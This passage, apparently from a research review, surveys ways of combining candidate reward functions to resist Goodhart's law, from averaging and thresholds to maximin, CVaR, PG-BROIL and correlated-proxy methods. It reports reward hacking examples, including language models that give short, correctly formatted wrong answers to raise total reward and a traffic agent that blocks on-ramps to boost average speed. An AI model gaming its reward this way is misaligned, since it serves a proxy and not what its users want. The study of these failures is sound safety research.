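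But the agent isn't limited to those two policies. One commenter objected that it can look for another policy that scores very highly on the proxy and that the condition doesn't cover, perhaps one that makes 990,000 pieces in some other way. Armstrong agreed that a single piece of information can't help much. The averaged reward has changed, but the agent still looks for the policy that maximises it.

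### The left-right robot

Armstrong later argued that ignoring a candidate can be the right thing to do. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, a robot can move between left, middle and right squares. One candidate gives a point for each turn on the left, and the other a point for each turn on the right. The robot gives them probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 per cent and will never learn more. A turn on the left is therefore worth 0.501 expected points and a turn on the right 0.499, so the robot goes left and stays there for ever, ignoring the second candidate even though it is almost as likely to be correct.

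Serving only the more probable wish might be acceptable to people who don't yet know whose wish that will be. Suppose one person cares only about turns the robot spends on the left, and another only about turns on the right. They must agree on a policy before they know whose wish will get the higher probability, and each has an even chance. A robot that serves only the more probable wish gives each of them, on average, 500 turns out of 1,000. A robot that shuttles between the two sides spends every second turn in the middle, so each person gets 250. Both people would choose the first robot, although the person whose wish turned out less probable would regret it later.

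Shuttling is an especially wasteful way to share, though. A robot that spent half its time on one side, crossed once and spent the rest on the other would waste only one turn and give each person almost 500 turns for certain. People who value every turn equally should hardly care whether they get this or a 50% chance of all the turns. Armstrong's argument therefore depends on the candidate reward functions being linear in the number of turns. Armstrong doesn't think this linearity holds for the things people really value, because a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

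The agreement also depends on each wish having an even chance of being the more probable one. Someone who knew that their wish would usually be the less probable one would not agree to a rule that serves only the more probable wish. Armstrong expects the true reward to be at this disadvantage. It is probably complicated, and a learning method that favours simple explanations will give it less probability than simpler candidates that leave out something important.

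### Demski's objections

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski had already questioned whether averaging could solve the problem, pointing out that a weighted average of several nearly right functions is another nearly right function. The average may be closer to the right function, and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski expects it to fail about as badly in the end.

Averaging also gives the agent little reason to hedge. In the table above, an agent that weights the candidates equally chooses X over Y, losing 14 points on candidate 1 to gain 8 on each of the others. Demski argues that an agent will do something terrible according to one candidate if it brings a moderate gain on many others.

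Demski estimates that the agent is sure to take the true reward into account only if its weight is more than one half. Suppose that scores on every candidate run from 0 to 1 and that the true reward has weight 0.49. A plan that scores 0 on the true reward and 1 on everything else averages 0.51, so it beats a plan that scores 1 on the true reward and 0 on everything else, which averages 0.49. The weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one candidate's points for another's, but it doesn't reserve a share of the resources for the true reward. If the wrong candidates have larger scales, even one half is too little. For example, if plan X's two good scores rose from 12 to 120, the agent would choose X for any w below 0.86.

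That is a worst case, and real candidates should overlap, because their weights all depend on how well they fit the same evidence. Demski's concern is that they give similar scores to familiar plans but different scores to strange ones. Suppose there are ten equally weighted candidates. A familiar plan scores 5 on all of them, and a strange one scores 20 on six and −15 on four. The strange plan wins with an average of 6, despite its very low scores on four candidates. There are many more strange plans than familiar ones, so an agent that searches harder is more likely to find one like this.

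*AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, explains when averaging does help. It considers an agent that must choose one of many actions, each with a proxy score equal to its true value plus a random error. The action with the highest proxy score will probably have a true value below its score, an effect called regressional Goodhart. An agent that knows how the errors are distributed can calculate each action's expected true value from its score.

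In one of the team's examples, true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and some actions have much noisier scores than others. A very high score almost certainly comes from a noisy action, so it gives the agent almost no information about that action's true value. The expected true value is highest for actions with moderate scores and falls towards the average for extreme ones. An agent that averages correctly over the possible errors therefore avoids the actions with the highest scores, which is the caution supporters of uncertainty hope for.

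But the agent needs the right distribution of errors. The team also simulated safe actions, whose proxy scores are accurate, and unsafe ones, whose scores are mostly noise. An agent that knew which were which could avoid the unsafe actions, but one that had only an estimate could still choose them because of their high scores. The average it calculated was itself a proxy for the average it would have calculated with correct beliefs. Adding beliefs about how wrong that estimate might be doesn't solve the problem, because those beliefs can be wrong too.

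### Armstrong's answer

Armstrong replied that a true reward with a weight below one half is in serious danger only if it is roughly linear in resources. If the true reward instead falls steeply when something important is missing, and the candidates reflect this, an agent that averages over them has good reason not to neglect that thing.

An earlier post of Armstrong's, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, works through a case. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to divide among 1,005 variables. It knows that people care about five of them. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which. Spending has diminishing returns, and some variables are "stiff", which means that raising them to a given level costs 40 times as much. Each possible set of 100 gives one candidate, and the agent averages over them all. What it does depends on how each candidate scores the variables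 it contains:

- If the score counts only the five known variables, the agent spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves the other 1,000 at zero.
- If the score is the mean of all 105 variables that matter, the agent favours the known five, spends a little on each of the cheap unknown ones and almost nothing on the stiff ones.
- If the score is the lowest of the 105, neglecting any one of them ruins the result. With only a few stiff variables, the agent gambles that people don't care about them. With 40, the chance that people care about at least one is nearly 99 per cent, and the agent raises the stiff variables as well as the rest.

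In the last case the agent hedges, even though it still averages the candidates into a single function. It is cautious because each candidate already includes the designer's knowledge that a world missing even one important thing is bad. Averaging preserves that caution but would not create it if the candidates lacked it.

Someone must still supply the list of 1,005 variables. Commenters on the post also pointed out that raising one variable may lower another, and that a variable's relation to what people care about may change once an agent starts optimising. Armstrong thought that an agent would become more cautious if its candidates included these possibilities. Demski accepted that averaging needs a further assumption, but hoped that the way the candidates are learned would provide one. If the candidates all fit the same data, Demski reasoned, it should be hard to satisfy many of them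 while completely failing another. Demski doubted that this was quite enough.

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong lists four conditions under which a designer need not worry too much about averaging:

- The agent averages over the candidates, and does not simply maximise the most probable one.
- The ideal reward is in the family, and the learning method does not mark it down for being complicated.
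- The designer has put the candidates on comparable scales, so that the agent doesn't pour its effort into whichever is easiest to score on.
- If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the candidates include them.

Armstrong thinks the condition on the ideal reward is the hardest to meet, and it is also the one a designer is least able to check. Rohin Shah added in a comment that the analysis assumes the agent can't learn about its reward.

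### Gains from trade

When those conditions fail, the damage depends on how well one plan can score under several candidates at once. Armstrong adds two squares to the left-right world. One gives 0.7 points a turn under the left-hand candidate and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and the other gives the reverse. With the same probabilities as before, a turn on the first new square is worth 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or 0.600. A turn on the left-hand square is worth only 0.501, so the robot settles on the new square and scores 0.5 a turn under the less probable candidate instead of nothing. A robot that maximised only the more probable candidate would still go left.

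These are gains from trade, in which the score under each candidate falls a little short of its maximum but the total rises. Maximising the average can also make the outcome worse under one candidate. In Armstrong's next example, each new square gives 1.5 points under one candidate and −0.1 under the other. The robot chooses the square that favours the left-hand candidate, worth 0.702 a turn on average, and scores lower under the right-hand candidate than if it had stayed in the middle.

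Whether the agent chooses a compromise depends on the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of Pareto optimal policies. If the boundary bulges outwards, good compromises exist and small errors in the weights do little harm. If it is flat, every policy between the extremes is a mixture of them, and a tiny change in the weights can switch the agent from one extreme to the other, as with the left-right robot.

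Neth's example in *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how much a rounded boundary helps. A world can contain any non-negative amounts of happiness x and beauty y for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so each extra unit of either uses up twice as much of that limit as the one before. If the true reward is x + y and an agent maximises happiness alone, it ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than a starting point of 3 units of each.

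Now suppose the agent averages two candidates, happiness and beauty. With weights of 50.1 per cent on happiness and 49.9 per cent on beauty, it produces about 3.32 of each. With weights of 90 and 10 per cent, it produces 4.17 of happiness and 1 of beauty. Beauty drops to zero only when its weight is 5 per cent or less, whereas the threshold in Demski's world was one half under the same averaging rule.

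How rounded the boundary is for the rewards that designers actually want depends partly on how the candidates conflict. A summary of Armstrong's post in the *Alignment Newsletter* raised the concern that limited resources would set the candidates against one another. Armstrong replied that limited resources are compatible with gains from trade, as in most of the economy. The harder case is outright opposition, for example between a candidate that rewards creating as many flourishing lives as possible and one that rewards only preventing suffering. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, and maximising the average is likely to satisfy one at the other's expense.

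### Causes, correlates and missing variables

One commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, who had studied flawed metrics in public policy, thought that mixing candidates should work best against causal Goodhart. If designers mistake endorphins, the brain's own painkillers, for the whole of human happiness, an agent might fill the universe with drugged rats. If half the weight goes to another account of a satisfying life, the agent has reason to look for something that scores well on both. Drugging rats raises only the endorphin score, while truly satisfying lives raise both because satisfied people also have endorphins.

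Demski replied with an example of two candidate reward functions, one that counts paperclips and one that counts staples. Giving each a probability of one half doesn't push the agent to make both. The agent might look for an object that works as both, but if that object takes more than twice as much material as a paperclip, the agent does better to make only paperclips or only staples. The commenter accepted this in general but still expected that, when the uncertainty is about what causes what, actions that affect the real cause would tend to raise more of the measures than actions that game one of them.

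It is reasonable to expect averaging to stop narrow optimisation, but whether it does depends on how the options score. Suppose an agent averages two measures, one of which is endorphins, and satisfied people score 1 on both. If the same resources produced three times as many endorphins in rats, but the rats scored 0 on the other measure, the rats would average 1.5 and the people 1. The commenter conceded that the endorphin goal was probably too far wrong for averaging to repair. Averaging helps if the real cause scores nearly as well on each measure as the best way of gaming that measure.

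No choice of weights will help if all the candidates leave out the same thing. Neth discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) about worlds in which improving anything uses up limited resources. In these worlds, an agent that maximises a function omitting some features eventually drives those features to their lowest possible values. An average of candidates that all omit a feature omits it too, so the theorem applies to the average. Neth therefore warns that even a set of proxies can miss something that matters. Armstrong similarly says in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) that no function of economic output and human survival will make an agent care whether people are happy.

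Armstrong still defends averaging in that post. The candidates there contain three types of variable: some that add value steadily, some that a good world can't do without, such as conscious minds, and some that are disastrous if they fall below zero. Getting the number of important variables wrong does only moderate harm, but assigning a variable to the wrong type can be as bad as forgetting it. If someone has a good reason to prefer a more cautious rule, Armstrong would ask how bad the feared outcome is and how much value it would be worth giving up to avoid it, then include the answer in the average.

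A commenter objected that averaging fails against an opponent. Suppose a driver must choose a road and an enemy must choose where to lay landmines. A driver who averages over a fixed guess about the mines takes whichever road looks safest, and an enemy who can predict the guess will mine that road. The driver may do better to choose at random. Averaging never requires random choice, because the average is an ordinary reward function, and an ordinary reward function in a Markov decision process always has at least one best policy with no randomness.

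## Which combining rules make an agent serve every candidate?

An agent that maximizes the average of its candidate reward functions may score terribly on one of them if that lets it score well on the rest. Other combining rules limit this by setting a minimum score for each candidate or by transforming the scores so that a loss counts for more than an equal gain.

### Thresholds and priority orders

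Under the simplest such rule, the agent considers only plans that reach a set threshold on every candidate, and picks the one with the highest average. In the earlier example, plan X scored −10, 12 and 12 on the three candidates, plan N scored 10, −3 and −3, and plan Y scored 4 on each. An agent that only averages, with equal weights, picks X. With a threshold of 0, the agent picks Y because no other plan passes. Any threshold above −10 and no higher than 4 leads to the same choice.

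If the threshold is 5, no plan passes and the agent needs a fallback. Thresholded lexicographic ordering provides one by ranking the candidates by priority and capping each score at the threshold τ. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the formula for the capped score, min(τ, score), for a self-driving agent. The agent picks the plan with the best capped score on the first candidate, uses the second candidate to break ties, and so on. In the example, the capped scores on candidate 1 are −10 for X, 4 for Y and 5 for N. If candidate 1 comes first, the agent picks N, which scores below zero on the other two candidates.

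A designer can also use the priority order without any cap. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that maximise the first reward, then the second as far as the first allows, and proves that they converge. This suits a safety rule that should always come before the task. It works much less well for rival guesses at a single goal, because nobody knows which guess to put first, and the later ones matter only when policies tie on the earlier ones. Caps create more ties, but they make training less reliable. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) notes that earlier thresholded methods had no theoretical guarantees and that their agents sometimes failed to reach the goal.

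### Making losses count for more than gains

A concave transform needs no threshold. The designer passes each score through a curve that gets flatter as the score rises, such as f(x) = −exp(−x), and the agent maximises the weighted average of the results. Under this curve, raising a score from −3 to −2 adds about 12.7, raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.63, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 0.03.

With equal weights, the transformed scores average about −7,342 for X, −13.4 for N and −0.018 for Y, so the agent picks Y. With other weights, it still picks Y unless candidate 1's weight is below about one in 1.2 million or above 99.9 per cent, whereas ordinary averaging led to Y only for a narrow range of weights.

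This is a drawback when candidate 1 is wrong. An agent that gives candidate 1 a one-in-a-million chance of being right will still give up 8 points on each of the other candidates to avoid scoring −10 on candidate 1. A single mistaken candidate can therefore block good plans by giving them very low scores, even if the agent thinks that candidate is almost certainly wrong.

The curve also never rises above zero, so an agent doing well enough on a candidate has almost no reason to do better. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) tried to fix this in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. They took −exp(−x) from earlier work by Rolf, shifted it up by one so it passes through zero, and kept it only for scores of zero or below. For positive scores they used ln(x + 1), which flattens but rises without limit. They call such rules "soft maximin" because the agent gives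 most weight to its worst scores without ignoring the others.

### Diminishing returns and the left-right robot

The curve can also be part of the candidates. Armstrong's left-right robot stayed on the left for ever because every turn there was worth as much as the last. *When Goodharting is optimal* changes the rewards so that, after n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(log(n) + 1). This falls slowly towards zero, reaching 0.13 after 1,000 turns and 0.07 after a million. Eventually a turn on the other side is worth more, even after the robot discounts it for the time it takes to cross. Armstrong finds that the robot keeps returning to both squares for ever, at any discount factor below 1 and for any probabilities above zero.

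The robot may not go right for a very long time, though. If it gives the left-hand candidate a probability of 99 per cent, it goes right only when a turn on the left earns about a hundredth of what it did at first, which takes more than 10⁴² turns with this formula. With mild diminishing returns, the robot splits its time between candidates that are about equally likely, but gives almost none to an unlikely one.

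Smith and colleagues produced similar behaviour in a simulation. An agent moved between a food square and a drink square with an empty square between them, and collecting either resource used up some of the other. An agent that maximised the plain sum settled on one resource. With −exp(−x) or the version with a logarithm, the agent kept switching, spending about 56 per cent of its time on the drink square, 11 per cent on the food square and the rest on the empty one. The two curves led to different behaviour once the researchers added a square with gold, which did not run down. When gold was very valuable, the agent with the logarithm spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, and the agent with −exp(−x) spent 40.

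### Each outcome or the average outcome

If G is the list of total rewards from one run, a designer can apply a combining rule u to each run's G and then average over runs, which gives E[u(G)], or average G first and then apply u, which gives u(E[G]). The two are equal when u is a weighted sum, but they can lead to opposite choices when u is curved.

When Y scored only 2.5 on each candidate, a lottery that took X with probability 0.37 and N otherwise had a slightly higher expected score, 2.57. If the designer applies −exp(−x) to the expected scores, the lottery gets −0.076 and Y gets −0.082, so the agent takes the lottery. If the designer applies the function to each outcome before averaging, the lottery gets about −2,700 and the agent takes Y. So a rule that balances expected returns can still allow a disaster on any single run.

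Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, suggest when each version makes sense. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about that outcome, while a company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about the average. A defence against irreversible harm is closer to the patient's case. But a strict rule for every run can be too cautious. In an example from *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent that must meet a threshold for mission success in every episode can use only the safest policy, which is far worse for a user who cares about average results.

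Mertens and colleagues also simulated a month of work schedules for three people handling toxic substances, with each person's exposure as a separate reward. When they applied their rule to each month's totals, the agent rotated the tasks and kept everyone near the monthly limit. When they applied it to expected totals, the agent protected the two more experienced workers at the expense of the third. Their rule was an S-shaped curve that flattens out at very high exposure, so further harm to someone already far over the limit barely changes the score. Under a concave rule, that harm would count for more and more as exposure rose. The two versions also used different learning algorithms, which may explain some of the difference.

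Applying the rule to each outcome requires the agent to remember what it has already earned. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example with two rewards, in which the agent tries to maximise the lower of its two totals. Its first move earns 4 points on one reward at random, and its second earns 4 points on whichever reward it chooses. An agent that remembers the first result can always finish with 4 points on each. An agent that sees only its current position chooses wrongly half the time, so its lower total averages 2.

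Unlike ordinary agents, the agent therefore needs to observe its rewards even after training. This is easy in a video game but hard for a robot whose rewards came from motion-capture sensors in a laboratory. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but a model that predicts the average would give 2 points on each reward after the first move, an outcome that never occurs. With a large family of candidates, the agent would also need to keep a running total for each one.

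Applying the rule to expected returns makes the agent harder to train. Q-learning, a standard method, picks the best action using only estimates of the return each action will bring from the current state. But as *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) explains, the best action now depends on what the policy would do, and how it would score, in runs that went differently, because a low score on one candidate is acceptable only if other runs make up for it.

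Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the whole policy in whatever direction raises the objective, have a different problem. The right direction depends on the slope of the curve at the true expected return, but the learner can only estimate that return from sample runs. Suppose the true return on a candidate is 0, where the slope of −exp(−x) is 1. If half of the estimates are −3 and half are 3, the slopes at those estimates average about 10, so the learner gives that candidate about ten times too much weight.

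*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that earlier methods for this problem needed a number of samples that grew as 1/ε⁴ to get within ε of the best policy, compared with 1/ε² in ordinary reinforcement learning. Halving the error therefore took 16 times as many samples instead of four. The paper's method recovers the ordinary rate by using occasional large batches to correct the bias. The paper also proves that most of the bias cancels without any correction if the curve is sufficiently smooth. The curve −exp(−x) meets this condition, but a threshold doesn't because its slope jumps.

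### Putting the candidates on one scale

Multiplying all of a candidate's scores by 5 does not change which plans are best under it. But if the designer does this to candidate 1, the equal-weight averages become −8.67 for X, 9.33 for Y and 14.67 for N, and an agent that averages switches from X to N. An agent using −exp(−x) still picks Y. However, it switches to X if the designer instead divides every original score by 100, because the curve is almost straight over such a small range. Smith and colleagues designed their curves for scores mostly between −3 and 3, although the scores in their environments varied much more widely.

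The obvious remedy is to normalise the candidates, for instance by scoring the worst plan under each candidate 0 and the best 1. This cancels the factor of 5. X then scores 0, 1 and 1; Y scores 0.70, 0.47 and 0.47; and N scores 1, 0 and 0. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent picks Y.

But the result depends on which plans the designer includes. Suppose the designer adds a plan no sensible agent would choose, which scores −1,000 on candidate 1 and 0 on the others. Candidate 1's scale now extends down to −1,000, so X's normalised score on it rises from 0 to 0.98, although its raw score is unchanged. X now passes the threshold and has a higher average than Y, so the agent picks X.

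Dividing by the typical spread of scores is less sensitive to one extreme plan, but the designer must decide which plans are typical, and that set may change as the agent learns. Researchers working on side effects have instead divided by the effect of some mild action. Smith and colleagues propose dividing each candidate's scores by their average distance from zero. This keeps zero where it was, which matters for a curve that treats losses and gains differently. Armstrong recommends normalising but says each standard method adds small distortions.

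With language models, the reward scale can also change between prompts. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that different prompts allow different maximum rewards, and argues that training towards one maximum for all prompts encourages reward hacking. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalises each dimension of a learned reward separately, which shows when a model is raising some dimensions at the expense of others. This does not help if the learned reward is wrong about something its training data did not cover.

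### Tests in gridworlds

The main experiments on these rules give an agent one reward for its task and another for leaving its surroundings undisturbed. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) compared several rules based on priority orders with an ordinary single-reward Q-learning agent. They judged the agents by a third function, which expressed the desired behaviour and was hidden from every agent. They also found that noisy estimates of return cause trouble for such rules, because when a rule uses a threshold, a small error can change whether an action seems acceptable.

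Smith and colleagues reused four of these environments to compare their curves with the 2021 thresholded agent and with a plain sum:

- In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it is holding two. A dropped bottle breaks, which costs 50 points on the hidden score.
- UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick the bottle up again.
- In Doors, the agent can take a short cut, and loses 10 hidden points if it leaves a door open behind it.
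- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, and pushing it aside takes longer.

Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. The table gives mean hidden scores during training and then after it.

| Environment | Plain sum | Curve with logarithm | Thresholded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.5, then 27.4 | 6.5, then 36.0 | 1.8, then 36.0 |
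| UnbreakableBottles | 28.8, then 43.7 | 28.0, then 43.6 | 27.1, then 43.6 |
| Doors | −0.5, then 25.0 | 4.4, then 43.0 | 3.9, then 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −15.0, then −4.0 | −10.3, then 4.4 | 10.8, then 40.0 |

Both rules did much better than the plain sum in BreakableBottles and Doors, and the agent learned faster with the curve than with the thresholded rule in three of the four environments. In Sokoban, the agent mostly failed with the curve but succeeded with the thresholded rule. The shifted version of −exp(−x), without the logarithm, did worse during training than the plain sum in Doors and UnbreakableBottles, probably because it gave the agent too little reason to finish the task.

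The plain sum was not a strong baseline, however, because its weights were arbitrary. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the reward for avoiding disturbance by 100, the plain sum scored 36.0, 43.6, 43.0 and 40.0 after training, each within 0.1 of the best result in the table for that environment. When they divided that reward by 100, the thresholded agent fell to 17.3 in BreakableBottles, 25.0 in Doors and −4.0 in Sokoban, because its threshold no longer suited the scores. In these environments, a non-linear rule needed less tuning of the weights, but a thresholded rule also needed its threshold tuned.

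The thresholded agent also sometimes froze during training. When it held two bottles, it could neither put one down nor walk on without risking a breakage, so it avoided finishing. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis and expect it to get worse with more objectives, since almost any action will score badly on one of them. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the non-linear rule blocks an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan is left.

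### Does balance reduce reward hacking?

These experiments don't show that balancing protects against Goodhart's law. In an earlier version of the work, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2021), Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas argued that it should, because no single measure comes under too much pressure if the measures are not closely correlated and none can dominate. In the 2022 paper, they say they did not test this directly and leave it to future work.

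More recent work with language models comes closer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training an agent on a weighted sum of five rewards, one for correct answers and the others for good habits such as avoiding redundant steps. At around step 1,302, the scores for good habits were still rising, but accuracy had begun to fall. A sum counts each reward regardless of the others, so the model could earn the easy ones without getting the answer right.

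Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same effect and tried to prevent it. They trained models to solve mathematics problems with equal rewards for accuracy, correct format and suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model learned to give short, correctly formatted wrong answers. Training then had few correct answers left to reinforce.

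The proposed remedy is to change the weights during training, raising them for rewards that lag behind the others, fluctuate or have stopped improving. A concave rule has a similar effect because its slope is steepest where the score is lowest. On three sets of test problems, one model averaged 55.9 per cent accuracy before either kind of training, 37.5 per cent after training with fixed weights and 60.7 per cent after training with changing weights. But the fixed-weight version scored higher on the equal-weight average of accuracy, format and length, at 75.4 against 66.8.

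So balancing can prevent the kind of reward hacking in which easy rewards crowd out a hard one. It helped here because the reward that lagged was the one of the three that measured the true goal. If a mistaken reward had been the hardest to satisfy, the same method would have pushed the model towards that one instead. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of balancing and averaging on rival reward functions for the same task when some of them are wrong.

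### Is a single number enough?

Some prominent researchers think reinforcement learning doesn't need separate rewards. Sutton said bluntly in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem." In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton later argued that maximising a single number could explain intelligence in general, and that this number could represent a weighted combination of objectives. They also preferred a general method to specialised ones for problems with several objectives.

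Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley replied in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that having a single objective is a special case of having several. In the paper they were answering, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles goes on to develop new technologies and build a corporation. This example struck them as similar to the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

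Their technical argument is that there may be no weights that lead to the best compromise, as with plan Y when it scored 2.5. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) discusses the same weakness and tests an alternative, Chebyshev scalarisation, in which the agent minimises its largest weighted shortfall from the best score known for each objective. In the original table, the largest shortfalls are 20 for X, 8 for Y and 15 for N, so an agent with equal weights would pick Y. In the paper's experiments, though, the performance of both rules depended heavily on the shape of the Pareto boundary, and good weights were hard to find.

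A designer can apply a non-linear rule outside the agent and give it the result as an ordinary reward. But Vamplew and colleagues point out that the agent then receives no reward until the end of each episode, which makes learning slow, and that it still needs the running totals. This approach also works only for rules that apply to each outcome, since the reward for a single run can't depend on the average over all runs. If people's priorities change, an agent trained only on the combined reward must learn again, whereas one that has learned about each reward separately can adapt more quickly. But learning about them separately takes more computation and relies on less mature algorithms.

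Vamplew and colleagues make a good case for splitting the reward into several channels when the combining rule is nonlinear or likely to change. If the rule is a fixed weighted sum, separate channels may help people see what the agent is trading off, but they don't change which policy is best.

### When few candidates track human values

A balancing rule divides the agent's effort among the candidates, so it helps people only if some of those candidates reflect what people value. Suppose there are ten equally weighted candidates, and the value of each rises with the logarithm of the resources the agent spends on it. The best policy then spends a tenth of the resources on each. If only one candidate is right, only a tenth of the resources go towards what people value. An agent averaging candidates with no diminishing returns might have spent nothing on that candidate, but people still lose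 nine tenths of the possible value if what they value grows in proportion to resources. Even the tenth may be worth nothing to them if the best candidate is a distorted version of what they wanted.

The usual reply is that getting some of an agent's goals right should be easier than getting all of them right, and that a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good one. This is reasonable when pursuing the wrong candidates only takes resources away from the good one, but much weaker when a wrong candidate rewards something harmful, because an agent that balances its candidates then has a reason to do some of the harm.

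## What does guarding against the worst candidate gain, and what does it cost?

Maximin, the most cautious way to combine the candidates, maximises the agent's lowest score across them. It needs no probabilities, thresholds or curves. But, as with a steep curve, a single mistaken candidate can block good plans, so the agent's behaviour depends heavily on which candidates the designer includes.

### Maximin, regret and the tail

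In the earlier example, the worst scores are −10 for plan X, 4 for plan Y and −3 for plan N, so maximin picks Y. The rule works badly when one candidate gives every plan a low score. If the designer subtracts 20 from every score on candidate 1, that candidate still ranks the plans in the same order, but the worst scores become −30, −16 and −10. The agent switches to N, which is best on candidate 1, and ignores the other two candidates.

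Minimax regret avoids this problem. It is the Chebyshev rule with equal weights. A plan's regret on a candidate is how far its score falls below the best score any plan gets on that candidate. With this rule, the agent picks Y whether or not the designer subtracts the 20. But regret depends on which plans are available. A new plan that does very well on one candidate raises every other plan's regret on that candidate, and this can change the choice between two old plans.

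Neither rule depends on how likely the candidates are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it averages a plan's scores over a tail, meaning the plan's worst scores up to a set share of the probability, such as 5 per cent. With three equally likely candidates, a tail of one third gives the same choice as maximin, and a tail of 100 per cent is ordinary averaging. The agent picks Y for any tail up to about 92 per cent. A candidate with a probability of one in a million can by itself determine a maximin agent's choice, but it makes up only one part in 50,000 of a 5 per cent tail.

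### Tuning between the average and the tail

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, mixed averaging with CVaR. Their method, PG-BROIL, maximises

λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the scores).

At λ = 1 the agent only averages, and at λ = 0 it attends only to the tail. An earlier version from 2020 used linear programming, so it needed a finite set of states and a known environment. PG-BROIL learns by trial and error instead:

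1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the same runs under every candidate.
3. Find the candidates on which the policy does worst.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its scores on all the candidates, giving extra weight to the worst ones.

With λ = 0.8 and a 5 per cent tail, a candidate in the tail gets six times the weight of an equally likely candidate outside it. Scoring the runs many times takes more computation, but the agent doesn't need more experience.

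In one test, a robot on its way to a goal could cross a grey area. Being there earned 5 points on average, but carried a 5 per cent chance of losing 500. With a high λ the robot drove straight through, and with a low λ it took a longer route around the area. But at λ = 0 it did worse on both the average and the tail than at λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable near zero because candidates abruptly enter and leave the tail.

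In a second test, a robot had to learn to collect litter, with candidate rewards inferred from three comparisons between demonstrations. These were too few to show what mattered. The robot in the better demonstration had usually spent more time in a white area, so a reward for being there fitted the comparisons quite well. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces of litter per episode, compared with 2.6 for an agent that maximised the single most likely reward and 1.6 for one that maximised the average of the candidates. Many of the candidates penalised being in the white area, so an agent that guarded against them couldn't earn its reward by idling there.

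This is good evidence for hedging, because PG-BROIL and the averaging agent inferred their candidates by the same method but combined them differently. In a boxing game, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, and none of five other methods averaged more than 1.7. But in both tests, Javed and colleagues reported the value of λ that worked best. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess that value.

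### Defining the family by correlation

PG-BROIL needs a list of candidates and their probabilities. Later work replaced the list with a condition that any plausible reward must meet. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in behaviour they are used to. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that some base policy visits. The proxy may be wrong by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches.

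In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed and the true reward is short commutes, and the two are correlated when everyone drives normally. An agent that maximises average speed parks its cars across the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the agent earns less true reward than the base policy.

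Their remedy, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for visiting states and taking actions more or less often than the base policy does. The penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), so the agent can depart further from the base policy when the proxy is more reliable.

Penalising changes in visits matters because small changes in actions can add up. Developers of language models usually penalise only changes in the model's outputs, which is equivalent when the model gives a single reply. But when an agent controls a patient's insulin for days, giving slightly less each time can leave the patient with dangerous glucose levels. In the insulin simulation, an agent trained on the proxy alone scored −599,000 on the true reward, while the base policy scored −72,600. An agent trained with a penalty on actions scored −74,800. With a penalty on visits,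 the score was −47,600, close to the −43,400 of an agent trained on the true reward.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

ORPO still trains on one proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) used the same assumption to define a family of candidate reward functions and applied maximin to it. They call the base policy the reference policy.

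1. Rescale the proxy so that, under the reference policy, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
2. Let the family be every reward function with correlation r to the proxy under the reference policy. The candidates can all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because other values would not change which policy is best.
3. For any policy the agent might follow, find the member of the family that gives it the lowest return.
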